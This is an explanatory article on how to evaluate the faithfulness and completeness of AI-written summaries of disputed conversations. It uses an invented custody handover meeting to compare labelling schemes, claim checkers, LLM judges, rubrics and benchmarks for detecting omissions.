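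Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, tried to record the reason. They call a summary sentence ambiguous when it has more than one correct interpretation in the context of the source, and the interpretations lead to opposite judgements of its faithfulness. Professional linguists looked for such sentences in summaries of council meetings and found 131 among 770, or 17%. They sorted them into 16 types, most of which fall into three groups:

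- **Implicit reasoning.** The summariser drew a conclusion that a checker cannot trace directly to the source.
- **Meaning.** The wording is vague, has two possible structures, or is more general or more specific than the source. In one of their illustrations, "playground equipment" becomes "swings and slides". Replacing "all of it" with "the handovers" is the same kind of change.
- **Context.** The summary drops a qualification or merges separate pieces of information. "For an hour and apologised" does this by joining Dana's figure to Luis's account of what he said.

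The initial annotators' agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was only about 0.40. It rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed every case and made the final decision, so the higher figure reflects expert review rather than the agreement to expect from two ordinary raters. Koupaee and colleagues also found far more ambiguity than Ding and colleagues (17% against under 1%). Meetings may be harder to summarise than news, but the definitions also differ, so a deduction labelled ambiguous under one scheme may be labelled implicitly supported under the other.

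Koupaee and colleagues also tested an automatic method, in which four copies of a language model debate each summary for up to three rounds. Two start from the position that the summary is faithful and two from the position that it is not. A model then reads the arguments and calls a sentence ambiguous if both sides made sound arguments. The method reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% (the average of its success rates on ambiguous and unambiguous sentences; guessing scores 50%). The same model scored 59.3% with the list of types but no debate.

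The method could mislabel disputed sentences as ambiguous. One side would defend "for an hour" with turn 1, the other would attack it with turn 2, and both arguments would be sound. The model would then probably call the sentence ambiguous, although its meaning is clear and the parents just disagree. Koupaee and colleagues recommend removing ambiguous sentences before scoring faithfulness. For the handover meeting, that could remove most of the contested points.

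### Plausible inferences stated as fact

Some errors are hard to label because they are probably true. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call them circumstantial inferences, meaning claims that are plausible given the conversation but that nobody stated. In one of their examples, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls him "their son".

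These inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, two general-purpose language models, but only 1% of those by BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. Ferracane and colleagues explain that speakers leave out what they both know, and a capable model fills the gaps. They consider such inferences reasonable in casual chat but not in medicine, where a model might infer diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar.

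Even the casual cases can be doubtful. In another example, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible, but Peyton could just as well be Cameron's partner.

Later models still do this. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 wrote the dialogue summaries that scored highest for faithfulness, but it often added information that was not in the dialogue, such as a user's distress at an error. Another DeepSeek-R1 model scored the summaries and may have treated the same kinds of inference as fair.

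Ramnath and colleagues found in 2026 that added explanations, including reasons for a speaker's remark, came mostly at the end of summaries. Unattributed claims came mostly at the beginning, because people often open by explaining why they are asking and the summary repeats that explanation as fact. The handover summary also opens with an unattributed claim.

"Dana is worried" is a circumstantial inference from Dana's remark that Luis "gets like this when he drinks". An inference counts as supported only if it must be true given what the speakers said, and Dana's remark could instead express anger or a wish to score a point. The right label is "fabricated", with a note that the sentence is an inference, so that whoever corrects the system knows it was based on something Dana said.

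### Turning a dispute into a consistent source

Neither VeriGray nor FaithBench shows how its labels work on a dispute, because both teams removed passages that contradicted themselves. If an evaluator reads the parents' turns as facts, the transcript also contradicts itself, so it implies every sentence by the principle logicians call explosion.

One possible response is to use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement, such as those described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996). The transcript would then no longer imply that Luis is an astronaut. But it would still imply both that he left the boy for an hour and that he did not, so the summary's first sentence would count as both supported and contradicting.

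It works better to change the source, using the earlier solution of reading each turn as a record of what someone said. Let *p* be "Luis left the boy for an hour" and *q* be "Luis left the boy for ten minutes". The evaluator replaces *p* and *q* with two attributed claims:

- Said(Dana, *p*)
- Said(Luis, *q*)

The new source, *D*\*, is consistent and implies neither *p* nor ¬*p*. A summary that states *p* as fact is therefore fabricated unless outside knowledge supports *p*, while "Dana said it was an hour" is explicitly supported.

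This also preserves the assumption in VeriGray's definitions that the document and outside knowledge never conflict. Doorbell camera footage could show that what a parent said was false, but it couldn't contradict the record that the parent said it.

In the 1940s, the logician Stanisław Jaśkowski proposed something similar in a logic for discussions between people who disagree, which De Martin Polo describes in *Discussive Logic*. He suggested reading each statement with an unspoken reservation, either that it is only one participant's opinion or that it is true only on one acceptable reading of its words. The reservation about opinion suits Dana's hour, and the one about meaning suits Luis's "all of it", because knowing who said those words does not settle what they meant.

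In Jaśkowski's 1948 version, two statements from a discussion do not automatically combine into one. That rule would rule out the summary's first sentence, because the hour comes from Dana and the apology from Luis, and neither parent's account has him leaving the boy for an hour and then apologising.

Journalists often attribute claims this way. In one VeriGray passage, Turkey "insists" that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave Turkish airspace, while Russia "says" the jet was over Syria. The countries disagree, but the passage does not contradict itself, because it attributes each claim to the country that made it. The speakers' names in a transcript also show who made each claim, as long as the evaluator reads them that way.

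An evaluator who adopts the VeriGray scheme should drop its special rule for quotations. Ding and colleagues treat a quotation with a clear source as reliable and allow a summary to state its content as fact. Under that rule, a summary could state "for an hour" as fact, because the transcript clearly identifies Dana as the source. Their instructions to models that check summaries contain a better rule: wording weaker than the source may be acceptable, but stronger or more certain wording suggests fabrication.

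Attributing every claim to a speaker would go too far, however, because Dana and Luis agree on some points. *Finding Common Ground* (Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to record such agreement. Annotators divided phone calls between friends or relatives into separate claims. For each claim, they noted whether each speaker believed it, thought it possible, denied it or expressed no view, and then whether the two had jointly accepted or rejected it. When one caller asks, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?" and the other answers, "No. Not really", both accept that the question was asked, but the claim inside it is rejected. Four annotators reached an agreement of 0.70, although the dataset had only four conversations.

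Recording what opponents in a dispute commit themselves to is safer than recording what they believe. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) treats conversation as a series of commitments that speakers make in pursuit of their goals. Dana may think it was half an hour, but she has committed herself to saying it was an hour.

| Claim | Dana | Luis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis left the boy on the step | Asserts it | Accepts it, disputing only the time | Agreed |
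| It lasted an hour | Asserts it | Denies it | Disputed |
| Luis said "sorry" | Accepts it | Asserts it | Agreed |
| He was really apologising | Seems to doubt it | Implies it | Disputed |
| Luis used to drink | Implies it | Implies it ("since March") | Agreed |
| Luis drinks now | Implies it | Denies it | Disputed |

The evaluator can then add the agreed claims to *D*\* as plain statements, which a summary may repeat without attribution. The worker's promise to ring should be included too, since nobody objected to it. Both parents could still be wrong about something they agree on, but the note would not mislead a reader about the meeting.

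### Labelling the handover summary

Some sentences need more than one label because they combine several claims. The table uses "unattributed" for a speaker's disputed claim that the summary presents as fact, because "fabricated" is a poor label for something Dana really said.

| Words in the summary | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Luis left the child on the step" | Explicitly supported | Both parents accept it |
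| "for an hour" | Unattributed | Only Dana said so, and Luis denied it |
| "and apologised" | Ambiguous: explicitly supported or unattributed | He said "sorry", but Dana disputes that it was a real apology |
| "He finds the handovers too much" | Ambiguous: implicitly supported or contradicting | It depends on what "all of it" meant |
| "Dana is worried" | Fabricated (inference) | She made a complaint and did not mention worry |
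| "about his drinking" | Unattributed | The phrase assumes that Luis drinks now, which he denied |
| "The worker will ring both parents on Thursday" | Explicitly supported | Turn 9 |

If Luis meant the arrangement for sharing the boy when he said "all of it", then "the handovers" is slightly too narrow, but the source implicitly supports the sentence. If he meant his life, the right label is less obvious. His life includes the handovers, so an evaluator applying the label strictly would still mark the sentence as supported and miss what may be the summary's most serious error.

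But Ding and colleagues count the ordinary conventions of conversation as part of the source. By those conventions, a reader told only that Luis finds the handovers too much will assume they are his whole complaint. When the worker offered Luis that explanation, he gave a broader one, so on this reading the label for the sentence is "contradicting".

The evaluator should record both labels and act on the worse one, because the sentence concerns someone's safety. The rewrite suggested earlier, which quotes "all of it" after the worker's question, is explicitly supported on either reading. "Luis said he wanted to die" fails on both, because even on the more serious reading it is more definite than anything he said.

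### The cost of extra labels

Extra labels take time and make raters disagree more, as the figures from FaithBench and the council meetings show. That disagreement makes it harder to tell whether one product is better than another. An evaluator with a few hundred notes and two part-time raters might reasonably prefer a simple label that both can apply consistently.

But a simple label can hide disagreement without removing it. FaithBench's figure of 0.748 covers only the consistent and unwanted classes, which leaves out the cases people found hardest. An evaluator can also merge detailed labels later, as Ding and colleagues did when they compared automatic checkers, but would have to reread everything to recover the detail from a two-way label.

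Simplifying further to one label for a whole summary is riskier still. *Averaging Bias* tested whether people who give a single label follow the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. On two of four datasets, their labels consistently matched the average quality of the sentences better than the strict rule, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. In one dataset, five language models all flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. A manual check of 28 flagged sentences from that dataset confirmed that 22 were errors. A rater who found the handover summary mostly right could likewise label it faithful.

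The extra time need not be large, because most sentences are easy. In VeriGray, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages could set aside more than 60% of sentences as safe, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful, so people could concentrate on the rest. But that result comes from passages without contradictions. In a disputed conversation, a model might mark "for an hour" as safe because the words appear in turn 1, so a person should still check every sentence that involves a disputed point.

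The objection is stronger against very detailed schemes. Few evaluators need 16 types of ambiguity, and a label is useful only if it leads to a different correction than the other labels would. For notes of disputed conversations, five labels are probably enough: supported, contradicting, fabricated, unattributed and ambiguous.

Raters who label a sentence "ambiguous" should have to write out both readings and the label that follows from each, because otherwise "ambiguous" gives them an easy way to avoid a decision. Writing out both readings is easy for "all of it" but hard for "its airspace" in the passage about the jet. One summary of that passage said that Turkey warned the jet to leave Syrian airspace. Ding and colleagues labelled this ambiguous because of the word "its", but Turkey was surely talking about its own airspace, and the FaithBench annotators had all marked the sentence as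 a plain error.

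## Checking what the summary says

With an accurate transcript and a set of labels, an evaluator can check each statement in the summary against what the speakers said. Checking thousands of summaries by hand is impractical, so most evaluations use software. Much of that software is based on tools for checking summaries of news articles. An article usually gives one account of events, and these methods work less well when a transcript contains two.

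### From word overlap to small claims

| Method | What it compares | Score | What it can miss at the handover meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | The summary and a reference summary | Share of words or phrases in common | A missing "not" |
| Entailment model | Each summary sentence and passages of the transcript | Probability that a passage implies the sentence | A denial in another turn |
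| Question answering | Answers found in the summary and in the transcript | Share of answers that match | A second, conflicting answer |
| Small claims | Each claim in the summary and the transcript | Share of claims with support | Who made the claim |

ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. If the reference is "Luis said he had not had a drink since March", the summary "Luis said he had had a drink since March" reverses the meaning but shares nine words with it. ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, doubles the nine and divides by the 19 words in the two sentences, which gives 0.95 out of 1. The correct summary "He denied touching alcohol since March" scores only 0.38.

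Overlap can still help to rank whole systems. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition that ranked entries by how well their keywords matched those in a reference. Across 21 entries, the scores had a correlation of 0.91 with a language model's faithfulness ratings, although language models had also written the references. Scores for single notes are less informative. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci inserted an unconfirmed diagnosis into hospital records and had language models summarise them. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 16% to 25% of its summaries, depending on the type of diagnosis, but the standard quality scores did not detectably change.

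An entailment model can check a summary without a reference summary. One common design scores each summary sentence against every passage of the source and keeps the highest score. In the handover meeting, "for an hour" would score high against turn 1, and the method would keep that score whatever Luis said in turn 2.

Question-answering checks generate questions from the summary, such as "How long was the child on the step?", and look for the answers in the transcript. The transcript contains two answers, and a model that finds "an hour" first will report that the transcript matches the summary. The questions can also repeat the summary's assumptions. "What is Dana worried about?" can be answered "his drinking" without testing whether she is worried or whether he drinks.

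Newer methods split the summary into short claims that make one point each. The usual score is the share of claims that are supported, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out as a formula. Splitting helps find an error inside a mostly correct sentence. When *Averaging Bias* extended its analysis to these smaller units, a manual audit found unsupported claims inside sentences that people had labelled faithful. But the score gives every claim equal weight, so a note with nine trivial true claims and one false allegation gets 0.9.

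### Language models as judges

Most current checks use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to compare the summary with the source and report errors or give a score. Some judges give one verdict on the whole summary, while others split it into claims and return a label, a reason and a quotation for each.

*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the system that Cisco built for its Webex meeting software. Two language models each draft a structured list of a meeting's topics, points and decisions, and the system builds a reference from these drafts. A judge extracts the claims in a summary and matches them to the reference. On 114 meetings, three OpenAI models did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the best averaged 0.583. The system stores every claim and explanation, so a reviewer can trace a low score to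 a particular statement. However, the reference is largely machine-written, so it can contain the same errors as the summary.

AI judges can match people on simple questions. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge and human annotators with an expert's labels on 522 customer-support cases. The labels covered the customer's issue, the agent's commitment and truthfulness to the conversation. The judge agreed with the expert more closely than the annotators did on almost every measure, and it worked about 15 times as fast. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), a GPT-based judge and human annotators reached an agreement coefficient of at least 0.74 on whether meeting summaries contained errors. Both results come from older models, so current judges may do better. But a yes-or-no answer about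 truthfulness doesn't show whether the judge noticed that a summary left out "Dana said" and presented Dana's claim as fact.

In a harder test, Fox and colleagues made 202 flawed consultation notes by adding or altering one item in a clean note. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed version lower than the clean one, counting ties as half. Across eight judge designs, this rate ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, but it was much lower when the error was a missing fact. These figures are an upper limit, because in practice an evaluator has no clean version for comparison. On 300 physician-labelled medical texts, the best design caught 51% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts. Those texts had no transcript, so the judge had to rely on medical knowledge, and the result is only a rough guide to checking notes.

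The judge's instructions matter as well as the model. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) points out that clinicians readily accept inferences that a strictly instructed judge rejects.

### Current accuracy on interviews and meetings

The best public figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. Two of its 11 datasets contain summaries of conversations, one of media interviews and the other of council meetings. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

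| Checker | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 71.4% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.4% | 84.6% |
| Six leading systems, November 2026 | 72.4–75.3% | 79.7–83.7% |
| GauntletScore, 2026 | 74.7% | 80.4% |
| Unnamed frontier model, 2026 (sample of 272 claims per dataset) | 76.8% | 82.0% |

The first two rows come from *HalluGuard* (2025) and the rest from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson sell the GauntletScore system, which combines three models. Scores have barely changed in two years, even though models have improved greatly at other tasks.

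Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. On interviews, GauntletScore accepted 91% of the supported claims but caught only 58% of the unsupported ones. Two of its component models caught 47% and 43% when Hobbs and Hinson scored them alone. About a quarter of the interview claims were unsupported, so roughly one in eight of the claims that GauntletScore approved was unsupported. An evaluator should ask a vendor for both rates, because the share of unsupported claims caught is the one that matters for commission errors.

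Errors in the benchmark may explain part of the plateau. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 100 claims from each conversation dataset, half labelled supported and half unsupported. They reviewed claims where a language model disagreed with the label and gave a convincing reason. After the review, 56 of the interview claims were labelled supported, 31 unsupported and 13 ambiguous. For meetings, the figures were 56, 33 and 11. A judge that is right about a mislabelled claim is scored as wrong, so good judges are probably more accurate than the table suggests. However, the review would have missed wrong labels that every model accepted.

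Judges are worse at identifying an error's type than at noticing the error. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted six types of error in claims about news and encyclopedia articles. When a claim reversed the order or cause of two events, no general-purpose model identified the error type correctly more than 27% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 17% of the time. Small models that the researchers had trained on errors planted in the same way were correct 87% to 89% of the time. Such training helps, but the evaluator needs to know in advance which errors to train for.

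### Errors particular to dialogue

Ramnath and colleagues designed DIAL-SUMMER for errors that news-based schemes do not cover. A summariser has to condense many scattered turns into a few sentences and rewrite "I" and "you" in the third person. The framework therefore has two levels, with five error types for speakers and turns and five for the information within a turn. The examples below are invented for the handover meeting. The last two columns give balanced accuracy for deciding whether a summary contains the error.

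| Error type | Example from the handover meeting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speakers and turns** | | | |
| Wrong turn sequence | Luis denied drinking, and Dana replied that he gets like this when he drinks | 78% | 73% |
| Missed turn | No mention of turn 8 | 83% | 60% |
| Speaker misattribution | Dana said she could not do this any more | 71% | 73% |
| Speaker identity bias | The worker said *she* would ring (nobody gave the worker's sex) | None occurred | None occurred |
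| Viewpoint distortion | Luis left the child on the step for an hour | 78% | 57% |
| **Within a turn** | | | |
| Wrong linking | Luis said he had apologised in March | 69% | 54% |
| Changed meaning | He finds the handovers too much | 55% | 52% |
| Extrinsic conversation | The worker suggested mediation | 63% | 65% |
| Extrinsic context | Dana mentioned drinking because she was worried | 73% | 73% |
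| Missed conversation | No mention of "ten minutes" | Not tested | Not tested |

The order of turns can matter a great deal in a dispute. In the first example, every remark is genuine, but the changed order makes Dana seem to ignore a denial that Luis had not yet made.

Ramnath and colleagues studied 192 summaries of chats with an AI assistant that ran from 4 to 20 turns. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote the summaries. Two in-house annotators with experience of dialogue summaries checked each one for each type of error, marked the sentences involved and recorded their reasons. The researchers settled disagreements. They found that 70% of the summaries contained at least one error that added or altered something. Chats with an AI assistant are unlikely to involve disputes such as those over custody, so the error frequencies may not carry over to social work.

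The researchers gave four models a definition and examples of each error and ran every check five times. The two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, did worse overall than the two in the table. Newer models may do better than all four, but the differences between error types are still useful. GPT-5 was fairly good at detecting viewpoint distortion, the error in "for an hour", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not far above chance, so an evaluator can't assume that a strong general model will notice missing attribution.

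All four models were close to chance at detecting changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accepted changes that the annotators did not. The category is also broad, covering exaggeration, questions rewritten as statements and misread ambiguous phrases. These are common ways to distort a contested point, and a judge might find them more easily if it looked for each one separately.

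### Rubrics miss errors that nobody expected

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a text, such as "states when the worker will next contact the parents". Rubrics make a judge's score easier to explain, and several medical benchmarks depend on them. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score falls when someone inserts a known error. They tested answers to medical questions rather than summaries, but an evaluator of meeting notes could easily write the same kind of rubric.

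The researchers began with 490 existing pairs of correct and false medical answers. Detailed rubrics separated the pairs better than general ones, mainly because they included criteria that gave the judge specific facts to check. Removing those criteria from the most detailed rubrics raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

For the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from three medical benchmarks. Another model then inserted one of 13 kinds of error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a treatment unsafe for that patient, and left the rest unchanged. Software and a third model checked each change. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

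A judge scored the original and flawed answers with each benchmark's own rubric, and ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. The rubrics worked best on HealthBench, where the original answer had a win rate of 0.599, counting ties as half a win (chance is 0.5). The win rate on HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably because it has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven. Rubrics often caught a wrong treatment or advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. They were much worse at catching wrong doses and thresholds, although the reviewers agreed strongly that these errors could change a patient's care. Ties were still the most common result on HealthBench with two other judges.

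A rubric for the handover meeting might require a note to cover the incident on the step, any concern about alcohol and the next contact. The misleading summary meets all three criteria. A criterion such as "attributes the hour to Dana" would catch the error, but only someone who had foreseen the problem would have written it.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. When they added their error types to the rubric as criteria, the judge caught 91% of invented evidence but also flagged real studies as invented. For 380 pairs with tied scores, they also split the answers into claims and checked each claim against search results. This caught the inserted error in about 78% of pairs but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals. Checking a summary against a good transcript is easier because all the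 evidence is in one document. It makes sense to use a rubric to check for required content and a claim checker to verify everything the summary says.

### The handover summary in a claim checker

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) includes typical instructions for a model that checks medical notes against a dialogue. A claim counts as supported if the dialogue explicitly states the same or equivalent information. An inference that goes beyond the dialogue does not count, even if it is plausible. Applied by hand to the handover summary, these rules give the following results:

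| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luis left the child on the step | Turn 1 | Supported |
| The child was there for an hour | Turn 1: "for an hour" | Supported |
| Luis apologised | Turn 2: "I said sorry" | Supported |
| Luis finds the handovers too much | Turns 4 to 6 | Probably supported |
| Dana is worried about Luis's drinking | Turn 7 mentions drinking but not worry | Not supported |
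| The worker will ring both parents on Thursday | Turn 9 | Supported |

The summary scores five out of six, or 0.83. The one failure is Dana's worry, which is probably the least harmful error. The checker never tests whether Luis drinks, because the summary assumes this without stating it.

The claim about the hour passes because the instructions require the information to appear in the dialogue, and it does. Asking for evidence does not help if the checker sees only the evidence in favour of the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge receives a claim with a word-for-word quotation from a clinical guideline, and may use only that quotation as evidence. This is a sensible way to stop a judge from relying on outside knowledge. For the handover meeting, though, the summariser would cite turn 1, so the judge would never see turn 2.

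Showing the judge the whole transcript creates a different problem. *Verifiable by Construction* gives contradiction priority over support. If a checker applied that rule to every turn, both "an hour" and "ten minutes" would fail, the first because of Luis's answer and the second because of Dana's accusation. The checker has to account for who said what and what the other speaker replied.

### Adding speaker, speech act and certainty

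A claim record lists each claim with its speaker, how certain the speaker was, and the speech act, which is what the speaker was doing with the words. Five speech acts cover most of what a note needs: assertion, denial, question, offer and retraction. The record must also include the other speakers' replies, since a denial matters only in relation to what it denies.

| Claim in the summary | Source | Speech act | Certainty | Reply | Label |
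|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luis left the child on the step | Dana, turn 1 | Assertion | Certain | Luis accepts it | Supported |
| For an hour | Dana, turn 1 | Assertion | Certain | Luis denies it: "Ten minutes" | Unattributed |
| Luis apologised | Luis, turn 2 | Assertion | Certain | Dana disputes how he said it | Ambiguous |
| The handovers are too much | Worker, turn 5 | Question | None | Luis: "All of it" | Ambiguous |
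| Dana is worried | Nobody | None | None | None | Fabricated |
| Luis drinks now | Dana, turn 7 | Assertion (implied) | Certain | Luis denies it | Unattributed |
| The worker will ring on Thursday | Worker, turn 9 | Offer | Certain | None | Supported |

The second row now exposes the error, because the summary names no speaker for a claim that Luis denied.

The speech act is most useful in the fourth row. The word "handovers" came from the worker, who used it in a question and so asserted nothing. This gives a reviewer a reason to recheck a sentence that the claim checker would probably have passed.

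Certainty needs its own column. Nobody in the meeting hedged, but suppose Dana had said, "It felt like an hour." The summary "Dana said the child was there for an hour" would name the right speaker but overstate her claim. If she had later said, "All right, maybe half an hour," the record would also need to note the retraction, because a summary with only her first figure would misrepresent her final estimate.

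### Which fields a machine can fill

The template below has one record for each claim. An evaluator fills in the speaker, speech act and certainty twice, once from the transcript and once from the summary, because a mismatch between the two entries is an error.

| Field | What to enter | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary wording | The exact words | Program |
| Claim | One point, with names instead of pronouns; assumptions get their own record | Model drafts; person adds missed assumptions |
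| Evidence | Turn number and exact quotation | Model finds it; program confirms that the words match |
| Speaker | Who said it, and whom the summary names | Program for the transcript; model for the summary |
| Speech act | Assertion, denial, question, offer or retraction | Model drafts; person confirms |
| Certainty | Certain, likely, possible or unclear | Model drafts; person checks a sample |
| Replies and later changes | Any turn that accepts, denies, qualifies or withdraws the claim | Model suggests; person searches |
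| Label | Supported, contradicting, fabricated, unattributed or ambiguous | Rules, with a person deciding ambiguous cases |

Checking exact quotations is the safest step to automate, because a simple program can confirm that the words appear in the turn. Splitting the summary into separate claims is less reliable. In Farrow and colleagues' test with search results, the software extracted the planted error as a separate claim in 89% of cases. An assumption such as "his drinking" is probably harder to extract than a wrong dose.

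A program that copies speakers' names from the transcript will also copy any wrong names. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of work on transcribing meetings, notes that a language model can compensate for some errors in the words and speaker labels when it writes a summary. A sensible summary therefore doesn't show that the labels are right, and someone should check them against the audio first.

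Speech acts need more care, because rewriting a question as a statement belongs to the DIAL-SUMMER category that models detected worst. Designers may also leave out denials. *Quality Action Assurance* (2026) uses a similar record to check examiners' comments on medical students in virtual-reality exams. Each record contains the person, the action, the type of error, the reason and a quotation, and the system can flag an action credited to the wrong person. But the model's instructions are to ignore negations. Ignoring them may suit a list of what students did, but it would discard "I haven't had a drink since March" from the handover meeting.

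The evidence on checking certainty is more encouraging, though limited. Liu and colleagues had a language model mark whether each summary presented the inserted diagnosis as confirmed, possible or absent. A clinician on the research team, who could not see the model's answers, agreed with it on 22 of 24 pairs about whether the diagnosis had carried over. Looking for a named diagnosis is easier than interpreting a remark like "I can't do this any more", so a person should still check remarks that bear on someone's safety.

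Finding replies is the hardest part to automate, because a reply may come many turns later and share no words with the claim. Once the replies are recorded, simple rules can assign most labels. If the summary doesn't attribute the claim to anyone and another speaker denied it, the label is "unattributed". If the summary attributes the claim to the wrong speaker, the label is "contradicting". If it presents the claim as more certain than the source does, or turns an unanswered question into a statement, the label is "fabricated".

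An evaluator can test a model on these fields before relying on it. They take 50 summaries that people have checked carefully and make one change to a copy of each, such as deleting "Dana said", swapping two speakers or turning "might" into "will". They then run the model on all 100 summaries. For each type of change, they count the planted errors it catches and the unaltered summaries it wrongly flags. A model that catches swapped names but not deleted attributions can fill the speaker field for a routine booking call, but a person should fill it for a meeting like Dana and Luis's.

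## Finding what the summary leaves out

An evaluator checking the phrase "for an hour" knows what to look for in the transcript. But the handover summary omits Luis's denial that he drinks, so an evaluator working from it has nothing to look up. To notice the omission, they have to know what the parents said, decide that the denial matters, and then search the summary for it in any wording.

Omissions are also common, making up 54% to 86% of errors in three published audits of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues cite. In tests for the province of Ontario, 17 of 20 scribes missed key mental health details at least once, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

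### Models notice additions more easily than gaps

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to code. Ordinary software can do this perfectly by comparing the texts line by line. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a measure that combines the share of missing lines it found with the share of its answers that were right. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

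The researchers then retested three of the models with stray lines inserted instead of lines deleted. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of its input to the other parts, because a deleted line leaves nothing for attention to act on. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation.

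These models date from early 2025, and current ones probably compare poems better. But checking a summary is harder than comparing two copies of a poem. A summary should leave out most of the conversation, and it rewords almost everything it keeps, so a missing line is not necessarily an error. As Fox and colleagues point out, an evaluator also can't mark the gaps with placeholders without already knowing where they are.

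### A benchmark with known gaps

To test whether a judge can find omissions, researchers need notes with a known omission. Clinicians' reference notes had gaps of their own, so in August 2026 Fox and colleagues released a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error.

A language model listed the facts in each transcript, and the list then went through three further model checks for mistakes. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed by hand. The researchers then corrected each reference note against its list to make the clean version.

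Deleting a fact from a clean note was hard because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove a fact completely, a panel of models rejected 44% of the results, mostly because part of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes partial removals and records how much of each fact is left.

| What survives in the note | Omissions tested | Equivalent at the handover meeting |
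|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | No mention of Luis's denial |
| A fragment | 86 | "He finds the handovers too much", without "all of it" |
| A full restatement elsewhere | 57 | The section on concerns omits the denial, but the plan mentions that Luis says he stopped drinking in March |

Two models also graded how serious each omission was. They rated 151 as critical, meaning that the omission could change the patient's care or create a safety risk. They rated another 103 as supporting and 39 as peripheral. These omissions and the 202 added or altered notes described earlier made up the 495 pairs used in the main tests. The researchers set aside the other five pairs because they had used those consultations to develop prompts.

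### How eight judges performed

Fox and colleagues built eight LLM judges with the same GPT model by varying three choices: whether to ask about faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether to request a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers.

The table's "told apart" columns show how often the judge rated the flawed note below the clean version (0.5 is chance). The "flagged" columns show how often the judge flagged a note when given one at a time, as it would be in practice.

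| Asked about | Answer | Times asked | Additions and alterations told apart | Omissions told apart | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
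| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge was much worse at noticing missing content (0.50 to 0.63) than added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94). None was useful for finding omissions in a single note. The two that flagged over 40% of the incomplete notes also flagged about a third of the clean ones, so a flag was very weak evidence that a note was incomplete.

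The gap between additions and omissions persisted when the researchers ran two of the designs on a Gemini model. But one design did noticeably better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and fewer than 4% of the clean ones. A buyer should therefore test the model a vendor uses.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors and about the same share of the planted omissions. That was a different task, and nobody has yet tested human reviewers on this benchmark.

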